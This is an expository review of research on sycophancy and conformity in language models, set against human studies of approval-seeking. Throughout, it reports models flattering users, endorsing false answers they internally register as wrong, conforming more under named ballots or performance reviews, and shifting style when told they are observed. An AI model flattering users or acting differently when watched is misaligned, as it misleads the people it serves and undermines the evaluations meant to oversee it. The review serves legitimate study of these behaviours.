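Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to models that are now several generations old. The questionnaire measured extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism, of which only neuroticism is generally considered undesirable. The researchers varied how many items appeared together and started a new conversation for each batch. A batch of twenty items was far easier to recognize as a personality test than a single item.

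GPT-4 described itself more favourably when it was given twenty personality-test items at once. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its other four scores rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person past about 88% of the population. When the number of items increased from one to ten, Llama 3's scores shifted by 0.98 standard deviations and the older Llama 2's by only 0.18.

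Recognising the test does seem to matter, although larger batches could make answers more flattering without it. A model writes its answers in order, so a flattering first answer might influence the later ones. But when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, even single answers, which had no earlier ones to match, became more flattering, by about as much as when it saw five items. A general tendency to agree with statements can't explain the whole effect either, because the shift shrank by about half but kept its direction when the researchers reversed the wording of every item.

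Salecha and colleagues did not tell the models who would read the answers, whereas Paulhus varied the audience by comparing public and anonymous questionnaires. Personality tests are common in the text that models learn from, and a model could have learned to associate these tests with wholesome answers without predicting anyone's reaction.

Models can also flatter themselves on request. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model answered twice for each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the effect on each trait as

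$$d = \frac{\text{mean change}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}.$$

For example, if trying to impress raises conscientiousness by 0.6 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d$ is 1.2. When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, all 45 effects (five traits in nine models) were significant and in the flattering direction.

Okada and colleagues then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs, matching statements that were almost equally desirable. In one pair, the model has to indicate whether "Respect others" or "Remain calm under pressure" describes the person better. Only 4 of the 45 effects remained significant. The pairs recovered the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because there were half as many answers.

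Like the early experiments on ingratiation, this one instructed its subjects to make a good impression, so it shows that models can do so, not that they try to when nobody asks. The paired format reduces distortion, but its success doesn't show what caused the distortion. Because the two statements in a pair are equally admired, the format would work whether a model was planning to impress or merely drifting towards nice-sounding statements.

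Telling a model that it is being observed can also affect its style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026), copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. Over each debate, the variety of their vocabulary rose by 24.9% when the prompt said that university researchers were evaluating them, 22.2% when it said that an automated AI auditor was, and 17.7% when it described the researchers as an audience that was not evaluating anyone. These differences between groups of 20 debates are modest, and they concern word choice rather than agreement or praise.

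### A named ballot

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the human experiments on group pressure. Each of six models played one of 20 people at a meeting voting on whether to display apples or bananas. In the prompt, the model privately preferred one fruit, while the people it had consulted, four in the main comparison, preferred the other. Neither fruit was the correct answer, so the others' opinions were little evidence of anything but their tastes.

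One sentence in the prompt told the model either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger Llama 3.1 model (70 billion parameters) voted with the others more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the names but reacted strongly when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six models conformed more with a review than without one, the exception being the smaller Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters).

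The effect of the review is harder to isolate than that of the named ballot, because the prompt without a review explicitly promised that the vote would not count in one. The larger Llama already conformed every time on a named ballot, so the review couldn't have raised its rate. The difference in its case seems to have come from the promise making it conform less.

Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but they set most of the models to give their most likely answer with little or no randomness. The repeats were therefore nearly identical and add less evidence than 120 human participants would. Testing different wordings of "secret" and "named", and votes about things other than fruit, would be a better check.

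The researchers also recorded the larger Llama's internal activity just before it voted, as a list of numbers for each layer. They subtracted the lists for the secret ballot from those for the named one. They did the same for a prompt in which the other people had inspected the room's walls and lighting and one in which they had not. They intended the first difference to capture what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, and the second to capture informational influence.

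Bito and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the two differences, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. The similarity was below 0 up to about layer 25 and rose steeply in the last five layers, where the model finalizes its output. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have distinct internal mechanisms.

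The measurement can't yet support that conclusion, because sentences about ballots and wall colour mean different things and should change the network's activity differently even if neither affects the model's vote. The researchers would need to compare several wordings of each idea and show that altering one of the two directions changes one kind of conformity but not the other.

### The same answer without a speaker

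A model that follows a group might be seeking the group's approval, treating the group's answer as evidence, or reacting to seeing an answer repeated. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the group. They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions that had correct answers. After the model's first answer, they inserted text and asked again. Usually the text was six lines asserting the wrong answer that the model had considered most likely after the correct one.

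| Text before the second answer | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from named people in a chatty style | 66.8% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| A wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

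The bare assertion overturned most correct answers. Attributing it to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on made it less effective on average, and more effective in only two of the six models. Attributing it to experts added about 13 percentage points to its effect, but attributing it to a reference document, which can't approve of the model, added just as much. If the models had been seeking the speakers' approval, the assertion should have lost most of its effect when it had no speaker.

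Part of the 66.5% is probably general disruption. When the six lines repeated the correct answer a model had already given, it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. But disruption can't explain all of it, because lines asserting an option that didn't exist overturned only 15.2% of correct answers. Rewording the six lines made almost no difference.

The source still mattered somewhat. In a smaller test with two models, Hu and Qu added a short phrase to identical assertions to vary their stated source. The assertions overturned 98.7% of correct answers when attributed to "an expert", 91.5% when attributed to "a person" and 52.0% when described as an unrelated random string. The models seem to have given the text more weight when it looked like evidence, which fits informational influence better than normative influence.

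Deleting the peers still leaves a user whose approval the model might seek. A model trained to satisfy users might take the inserted line as a hint about what the user wants to hear. A wrong answer inside a "corrupted log" still overturned 67.7% of correct answers, which makes this explanation less natural but doesn't rule it out. Hu and Qu also never told the models that the people in the prompt would see their answers. Their experiment therefore shows that conformity can be common without an audience, but it doesn't rule out that an audience would have an effect.

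When asked why they had switched answers after a bare assertion, the models gave reasons related to the question's subject 95% of the time and almost never mentioned the inserted text, so their explanations were little help.

### Frontier models choosing words

The models in Hu and Qu's study were small, so the most capable systems might not share their susceptibility to repetition. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026. They had the models fill in the missing word in a sentence, a task well suited to language models.

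Each model first completed ten sentences 100 times apiece, which showed how often it chose each word. It then chose among four options, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often. One sentence described how Anna felt on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. Alone, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety". It chose "anxiety" 22% of the time after one participant had picked it, 96% after five and 68% after ten. When the participants picked "excitement", it never chose that word.

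The same pattern held across models. With ten participants, the share of answers matching the group rose by an average of 49 percentage points when the group gave a word the model already used often. For words the model did not use, the rise was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was somewhat similar, and 0 if it was very different. Adding participants beyond five increased the effect only a little, much as Asch found that adding people beyond three had little effect.

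Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link the words a model already used to informational influence and the words it had never used to normative influence. They say these are only labels for the two settings, and the normative label fits poorly. Asch's majority chose lines that were plainly wrong, and the nearest equivalent here is a word like "excitement", which the models refused. The models gave way where the group's answer was defensible, as a sensible person might, since "anxiety" is a good word for how Anna felt.

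The researchers did not include a version with the word but no participants, so some or all of the 49 points might come from repetition, as in the smaller models. The researchers also did not vary whether the participants would see the model's choice.

### Why the results differ

Whether a model gives in to a group depends at least as much on the task as on the model. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 open models, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers on multiple-choice questions but 71.0% on questions that required recalling a fact without options. A list of options may help a model keep its correct answer.

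Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of these experiments and behaves very differently across them. In the fruit vote it was the only model that hardly moved whatever the prompt said, and a researcher who had run only that experiment would have called it independent. In Hu and Qu's questions, however, a bare assertion overturned 68.6% of its correct answers, and the expert panel overturned 98.3%. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), it gave in to three unanimous peers on 90% of factual questions.

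The model may have held steady over fruit because the prompt stated which fruit it preferred, so it could vote by copying that word. Such details can matter a lot. Ni and Zou had models answer a question alone and then again after hearing from peers, normally with their first answer still in view. When the researchers replaced that answer with a note saying only that the model had submitted one, a small Qwen model gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who wrote down an answer first also gave in less often.

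Model size doesn't have a consistent effect. Among three Qwen models in Hu and Qu's study, the bare assertion overturned 62.1% of correct answers in the smallest, 73.3% in the middle one and 91.8% in the largest. The far more capable frontier models rejected every word with a very different meaning, whereas Hu and Qu's models switched to the asserted wrong answer 60.7% of the time even when it was picked at random. That contrast may reflect capability or the difference between a quiz question and a missing word. Testing this would require giving small and frontier models the same questions, with and without speakers.

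The public votes in these experiments were also less public than the spoken answers in the human ones. Asch's students could hear the people they were contradicting, whereas a model only reads that its colleagues will see its vote, and those colleagues don't exist. The researchers read the secret ballots as well as the named ones. The written answers of Asch's students weren't fully private either, but they were at least hidden from the group.

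The sentence about a named ballot may therefore prompt the model to play a role. A model trained on thousands of accounts of meetings could infer that someone in this one would go along with the others, and answer as that person would. It would then be portraying a person who seeks approval, which is different from seeking it. This is a particular problem for the fruit vote, where the model's name, job and preference all come from the prompt.

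In experiments where a user talks to a chatbot, the audience is closer to the one a chatbot has in practice. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more sycophantic when the prompt presents an exchange as conversational feedback rather than as an evaluation task.

### Which results look tactical

The fruit vote gives the best evidence of something like a tactic, especially in GPT-5.1, which reacted to a performance review but hardly to having its name on the ballot. Another version of the vote resembles a devaluation test, because the opinion of someone you'll never meet again is worth less. The prompt described the other people either as regular teammates who would keep working with the model or as temporary collaborators it would never work with again. Four of the six models conformed less with the temporary collaborators. The larger Llama couldn't show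 an increase because it already conformed every time.

The models changed their votes when they read the news, with no chance to learn by trial and error during the experiment. In a person, that would be evidence of planning. It is weaker evidence in a model, because its training may have included so many stories about teammates, strangers and performance reviews that it has a ready response to each. The model had also supposedly worked with the regular teammates before, which might make their opinions seem more trustworthy as well as more valuable.

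A better test would reverse what the audience wants, for example by telling the model that the reviewer marks down anyone who votes with the majority. A tactical model should then stick to its own fruit more firmly than on a secret ballot, while a model that merely associates performance reviews with compliance should keep conforming. Researchers could also say that the reviewer has resigned, which would leave the word "review" in the prompt but remove the reason to care about the review.

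Other results look more like responses to cues. Bito and colleagues gave six models a history in which people repeatedly backed a colleague in a green shirt, then presented the opinion of someone else in a green shirt. Three models followed the newcomer more than they followed someone in a yellow shirt, although shirt color would be a strange tactical reason to please someone. One model followed the newcomer less, and two never conformed in either case.

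Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a clearer case with an equally arbitrary label. They showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned no groups. When the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, the rate was 16.4% with blue peers and 4.2% with green ones. People show a similar but much larger bias towards their own group, so the models may have learned it from human writing. But belonging to Group Blue brought no benefits, and the prompt gave no reason to think that green peers were worse at the questions.

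Conformity in these models also fell from 13.3% to 6.7% when the researchers had them reason step by step before answering, and most of the group effects disappeared. If the models had been working out whom to please, reasoning should have helped them do it. But reasoning also makes a model better at answering the questions, so the models may have needed other people's answers less.

A model can also agree with its peers no matter who they are. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) assigned models private objections to a norm, such as returning to the office, and had them discuss it in a group. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors' public statements failed to oppose the norm. The prompts told the objectors that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the norm. Without those instructions, the range was 52% to 92%. Conformity did not differ significantly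 between norms that came from a vague peer signal and norms ordered from the top, whereas an ingratiator should care who holds power. However, the scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, so some objectors may only have been tactful.

Agreement with users shows a similar split. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models tend to agree more when the prompt includes any earlier context from the user, but they mirror the user's outlook only if that context reveals it. Agreeing more after any context looks like a habitual response to a cue. Mirroring uses information about a particular person, as a tactic would, although a learned tendency to echo opinions in the text could also produce it.

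Hu and Qu's bare assertions fit neither description well, because they name nobody to please and seem to work as evidence. A result that reverses the human pattern also fits neither well. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents running on the same model in a chat about a factual question and had three of them keep asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other seven for their answers in a separate call that no other agent could see. These seven gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns after hearing it, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%.

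Asch's students gave in much less when they answered privately, whereas these agents gave in more. An agent trying to please the group would endorse the false answer in the chat but answer correctly in private. Agents whose private answer was still correct endorsed the false one in only 2.3% of their turns.

The gap is partly due to format. The private question called for an answer, while in the chat an agent could ask something, hedge or change the subject. The private question also included an instruction to draw on the discussion, so the agents might only have been reporting what others had said, but the false answers persisted when Huang and colleagues asked for the agents' own views. When even a single agent asserted the falsehood, 44.8% of the others gave it privately at the end of the discussion, compared with 0.6% when nobody asserted it. An agent that had taken a repeated claim as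 evidence would behave this way with or without an audience.

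## Different kinds of sycophancy inside language models

An employee might agree with a manager to be kind, to get a promotion or to avoid an argument. Psychologists have only crude ways of looking inside the employee to find out which. Researchers can record every number an open language model computes while it reads a prompt and writes a reply. Several teams have used such recordings to study whether models agree with users through one internal process or several.

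### Reading and changing a model's activity

At each layer, a model's activity at a given word is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "sycophantic", from a weighted sum of the numbers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) gives the usual form,

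$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped curve that reward models use. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and then try the probe on new ones. If it does well, the activity contains information that goes with the label, but the model may not be using that information.

Steering adds a direction to the model's internal activity, and ablation removes one. Suppose the activity were only two numbers, (3, 1), and the second tracked praise. Steering by 4 would give (3, 5), and ablation would give (3, 0). If steering makes the model praise people more, the direction can produce praise. If ablation stops the praise, the praise depended on the direction. When the model has another way to produce praise, steering may increase it even though ablation doesn't stop it.

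### Three modes from human psychology

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, took three modes of sycophancy from human psychology: warm accommodation, strategic ingratiation and conflict avoidance. They wrote a character description for each and had one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, play the characters in 948 situations where someone pressured it to agree. It also played a neutral character and a blunt one. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private worries about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor and kept quiet about their worries, while the neutral character asked about the treatment plan.

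Another language model then read the replies and guessed which of the five characters had produced each one. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised strategic ingratiation in 72.0% of cases but conflict avoidance in only 18.7%, usually mistaking it for warmth. But linear probes identified the modes perfectly at every layer that Jain and colleagues examined, starting with layer 14.

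These two results come from quite different tasks. The judge had to work from the replies, while the probes learned from about 3,000 labelled examples and used activity from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. That prompt still contained the character description, which called the model "socially savvy" in one case and "highly risk-averse" in another, so a probe only had to tell the descriptions apart. It could presumably also separate descriptions that have nothing to do with sycophancy, such as those of a baker and a plumber. The internal differences that Bito and colleagues measured between secret and named ballots have a similar weakness.

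### Without the character descriptions

Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 scenarios with no character description, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. The warm accommodation scenarios featured a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the strategic ingratiation scenarios offered a chance of promotion or recognition, and the conflict avoidance scenarios involved an angry or threatening person. A new probe correctly distinguished the three modes in 58 of 60 scenarios (96.7%) at layer 18 and in all 60 at layer 22.

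This removes the character descriptions but leaves the descriptions of the situations. A probe that detected only whether a scenario involved distress, a reward or a threat would score just as well. The labels also record which mode the researchers intended to induce, and the probe again used activity from before the reply, so it could have scored perfectly even if the model had then answered everyone honestly.

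A harder test is to apply a probe trained on the characters to the scenarios without them. Without any adjustment, the probe was right 35% of the time at layer 18, when guessing would give 33%, and never more than 45%. The character prompts had shifted all the activity by a roughly constant amount, so Jain and colleagues centred and rescaled each set separately. Accuracy then rose to 81.7% at layer 22 but was between 45% and 65% at the other five layers.

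The two conditions therefore share something, but it may not be a mode of sycophancy. The description of the conflict-avoidant character mentions backlash and tension, and the matching scenarios contain hostile people, so a probe could transfer by detecting the theme of conflict. Strategic ingratiation, the mode closest to a tactic, transferred worst.

A classifier given only the words would help to separate these explanations, but Jain and colleagues report none for these scenarios. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran such a control in a related experiment, in which models either gave in or stood firm when a user objected. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one. In Gemma-3-12B, word frequencies alone scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91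 on opinions, barely below the probes' 0.98 and 0.93. The gap was larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where word frequencies scored 0.88 and 0.84 and probes scored 0.91 and 0.92. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that probes outperformed text-only classifiers by 15.2 percentage points in one Llama model but had hardly any advantage in a Falcon model. Probes can evidently detect information beyond the wording, but the amount varies by model.

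Calling a mode "strategic" doesn't make it tactical either. Jain and colleagues used a character description instructing the model to shift its position when agreeing would bring approval or opportunity, and its replies stood out mainly for flattery. They didn't test whether the flattery stopped when the listener had nothing to offer. A model could write such replies by imitating charming people, without predicting what the charm would achieve. The researchers describe the names as convenient labels and don't claim that the model has the corresponding motives.

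### Adding and removing the modes

Jain and colleagues next added eight directions for each mode to the model's activity while it played the neutral character. On average, this reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for strategic ingratiation, 86% for warm accommodation and 40% for conflict avoidance, but the standard deviations were 34, 230 and 232 percentage points. With four directions, the averages for warm accommodation and conflict avoidance were 121% and 153%. Only the result for strategic ingratiation looks dependable.

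Removing the directions changed little. On a scale where 0 means no more disruption than removing random directions and 1 means as much as wiping out the layer's entire output, no mode scored above 0.07. The researchers infer that the model encodes each mode redundantly, but there may be a simpler explanation. They removed the directions at only one layer and one position in the text, so later layers could still use the character description in the prompt.

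The modes' strongest directions also nearly coincide, so adding them may have made the model more agreeable in general. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that steering can turn one mode into another. They also tested 96 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Of these, 26 mattered more for warm accommodation than for the other modes, but none mattered specially for strategic ingratiation or conflict avoidance.

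Jain and colleagues found that the neutral character's activity was closest to conflict avoidance in 84.7% of situations, and they take this as a sign that RLHF makes models avoid conflict rather than seek approval. But the neutral description may resemble the conflict-avoidant one more than the others, and they didn't examine a version of the model from before RLHF. The neutral character's replies, however, were most often closest to strategic ingratiation.

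### Agreement, truth and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines its categories by what the model says, which avoids some of these problems. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who claims it is 6 is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is a remark such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right. The researchers used arithmetic and simple factual questions, and kept only those that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion.

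Subtracting the average activity without a behaviour from the average activity with it gives a direction for that behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, making them nearly perpendicular, though they moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

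They then steered three models along each direction. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change across layers in the targeted behaviour, then the average of the largest change in either of the other two.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
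| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Steering thus changed one behaviour without changing the others much. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions. When they did, they could no longer detect that behaviour from the activity, but they could still detect the other two in later layers.

The results are weaker on harder questions. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering could lower that rate by 4.5 points or raise it by 2.9, even though the researchers multiplied the direction by 32 instead of 4. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points, so the effect was still selective.

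The split between the two kinds of agreement doesn't have to come from two processes, because they also differ in whether the answer is true. Suppose a model registers only two things about an answer, whether it agrees with the user and whether it is false, and gives them equal weight. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 1), genuine agreement (1, 0), correct disagreement (0, 0) and incorrect disagreement (0, 1). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

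$$\text{sycophantic: } (1,1)-\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right),$$

$$\text{genuine: } (1,0)-\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)=\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23\right).$$

These directions are exactly perpendicular. In an early layer that registers only agreement, the second number is always 0 and the two directions are identical. Vennemeyer and colleagues found something very close to this.

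The same two features, a general tendency to agree and a general representation of what is false, could be enough to explain the selective steering. Adding the sycophantic direction would push the model towards agreeing and towards false answers. Both pushes favour agreement when the user is wrong. When the user is right, agreeing means giving a true answer, so the pushes cancel out and genuine agreement stays the same.

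Even so, a model that merely echoed its user would not need to represent whether the user was right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides more evidence that models do represent this. Pandey ranked the attention heads in each of twelve open models by how strongly they responded to a user's false belief, and again by how strongly they responded to false statements on their own. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but only changed accuracy at judging facts from 69% to 70%, which suggests that these heads help the model resist a user's mistake.

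Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. This agreement could still be a habit rather than a tactic, just as an employee who knows that a plan is weak can praise it out of habit.

### Facts and opinions

Many disagreements with users have no correct answer, so Baez and colleagues compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on one did nearly as well on the other, and the two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored above 0.9 on the kind they were trained on but between 0.6 and 0.7 on the other, and the similarity was −0.11. Steering with the opinion direction changed Llama's sycophancy on opinions by 59 points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by 19.

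Pandey found that agreeing with opinions and agreeing with false claims used many of the same heads, but their directions were nearly perpendicular in every model tested. This seems to conflict with the result for Gemma-3-12B, possibly because Pandey measured activity before the reply and Baez and colleagues measured it afterwards. By then the model may have written "You're right" whether it was agreeing with an opinion or a false claim, and word frequencies alone identified Gemma's sycophantic replies almost perfectly.

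The distinction has some practical value, whatever its origin. Using a single direction for both kinds of sycophancy, Baez and colleagues could reduce Llama's rate only to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before its replies deteriorated too much. With separate directions, they reached 9% and 7%.

### Separate tactics and a single aim

Jones also treated praise and agreement as separate tactics of ingratiation, but distinguished them by what people do and thought both could serve the same aim. An employee who both praises and agrees with a manager may want only a promotion. Separate directions for praise and agreement inside a model are therefore compatible with a single aim. They are also compatible with no aim, since any system that can both praise and agree must represent the difference somehow.

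Two behaviours can occur together even when they correspond to perpendicular directions inside a model. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people who rated chatbot conversations distinguished uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, but chatbots that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be both agreeable and flattering, which would produce part of that overlap.

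If a single aim controlled both tactics, a model should vary them according to what each user would welcome. Praise, at least, varies surprisingly little. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much four models praised users of different abilities for work of different quality. On reasoning questions, GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% of users at every level of ability, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised about 68% of the least able users and 51% of the most able. The researchers also estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, using a scale fitted to their own judgements. From the least deserving tenth of contributions to the most deserving tenth, deserved praise rose about 200-fold, but GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only about fourfold.

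Adding "What do you think?" to a message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%. That looks like a habitual response to a familiar cue, although a user who asks may be more likely to want a compliment.

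## Where the comparison between people and language models fails

In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish sharply between human and AI sycophancy. They say people flatter deliberately to achieve a goal, while language models agree with users because of their architecture, their training data and what developers optimised them to do.

The first half of this contrast is too simple, because human approval-seeking isn't always deliberate. Asch's students underestimated how often they had given in, and people unconsciously copy the gestures of someone they want to get along with. Du and colleagues may see human sycophancy as deliberate partly because they start from research on flattery and ingratiation, which often makes motive part of the definition, as Jones did. The word "sycophancy" also implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy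 Claims about Language Models*, trace it to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal gain. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive a model's answers, and they suggest using the term "agreeableness bias" in such studies. The lack of this measurement also weakens claims about approval-seeking, since an answer that annoys the user is a poor example of it.

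The two halves of the contrast are also compatible, because "goal-directed" describes the process that produces a compliment now, while "a product of training" describes how the flatterer came to be that way. The rats that stopped pressing for spoiled pellets were goal-directed, even though reward had trained them to press. Even if AI sycophancy comes entirely from training, a model could choose its replies by predicting how the user will react.

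### Hierarchy, initiative and onlookers

Du and colleagues note that human flatterers usually know where they stand in a hierarchy, whereas a chatbot may be an assistant, an expert and a confidant in one conversation, and has no career to advance. Models can still react to a description of rank, as most did when told in a prompt that a vote would count in their performance review. But the review existed only in the prompt, so the reaction doesn't show that the models had anything to gain.

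"Habit and Tactic in Human Approval-Seeking" also argues that skilled human flatterers take the initiative, for example by steering a conversation towards subjects that invite praise, while models mostly wait for users to reveal an opinion. This would fit the idea that models flatter by reflex, since a reflex needs a cue. But chatbots are built to answer messages, and even a calculating employee would look passive if they could speak only when the manager asked a question.

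Reciprocity matters less between users and chatbots than between people. People flatter each other, but users seldom flatter a chatbot because they gain nothing by it. A returned compliment is only one of many possible rewards for flattery, though. An employee who flatters a manager to get a promotion doesn't need the manager to flatter them back.

Du and colleagues note that coworkers can witness and ridicule flattery at work, while most conversations with chatbots are private. Ridicule is part of what an ingratiator stands to lose if an attempt fails. The compliment with a 10% chance of winning a 100-point promotion lost 8 points on average, but it would gain 10 if failure carried no penalty. Both a planner and a reward learner should therefore flatter more in private chats than in meetings, so a model that flatters more than an employee isn't necessarily using a different process.

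### Learning that stops at release

An employee can learn from every smile and frown, but a released language model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each involving new post-training. If a user replies coldly to a compliment, the model can take that into account for the rest of the conversation, but the reply doesn't alter its weights.

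Keeping a chatbot's weights fixed amounts to setting $\alpha$ to 0 in the rule for a cached value, $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$. The value then stays the same whether users thank the chatbot for its praise or ignore it. A habit built by repetition would also stop growing, so months of unrewarded praise could no longer distinguish the two kinds of habit. A chatbot that keeps flattering users who dislike it may therefore not have a stubborn habit, since its weights could not have changed either way. Researchers could resume training without the reward and measure how quickly the flattery fades, but they would be studying a changing model rather than the one people use.

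A quick change in behavior is also weaker evidence of planning in a language model than in a person, because the model's policy stays fixed during a conversation and only its input changes. A trained rule such as "praise less when the user asks for bluntness" would change the model's behavior just as quickly as a plan would.

Fixed weights make one part of testing easier, because the test itself cannot retrain the model. Researchers can also start every trial from exactly the same state, which is impossible with a rat or an employee.

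This difference between people and models may shrink. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, a company aiming to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Chatbots with memory can already carry information about a user between conversations. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

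### The user and the rewarder

A manager who enjoys an employee's compliment can also grant that employee a promotion. When a language model compliments a user, the rewards used to train it usually came from raters or a reward model, not from that user, and often concerned someone else's conversation.

This complicates any test that makes the user's opinion worthless. Telling a model that the user has no power and will never return removes a benefit that may never have been the model's reward. If the model keeps flattering the user, it may be acting out of habit, but it could also be tailoring its answers to a grader who likes warmth. Similarly, a shop assistant who compliments a customer who clearly won't buy anything may seem to be acting out of habit, but could be doing it because the shop's owner sends people disguised as customers to score the staff.

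The GPT-4o update of April 2025 brought the two roles closer together. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so the people receiving the replies supplied part of the reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much attention to short-term feedback.

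According to the later account, several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

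Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, but they haven't tested this. They reason that someone who writes a prompt containing a mistake probably believes it, and so may prefer a reply that agrees, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake.

The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but isn't a good test of it, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The roles also overlapped only partly, since one user's thumbs-up helped train a later version that talked to everyone. That user was more like a diner whose review affects how a restaurant treats future customers than a manager deciding an employee's promotion.

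In its accounts, OpenAI did not identify what had changed inside the model. Training might have strengthened a general tendency to be warm or improved the model's predictions of what would earn a thumbs-up from each user, and either change could produce too much flattery.

### Behaviour copied from people

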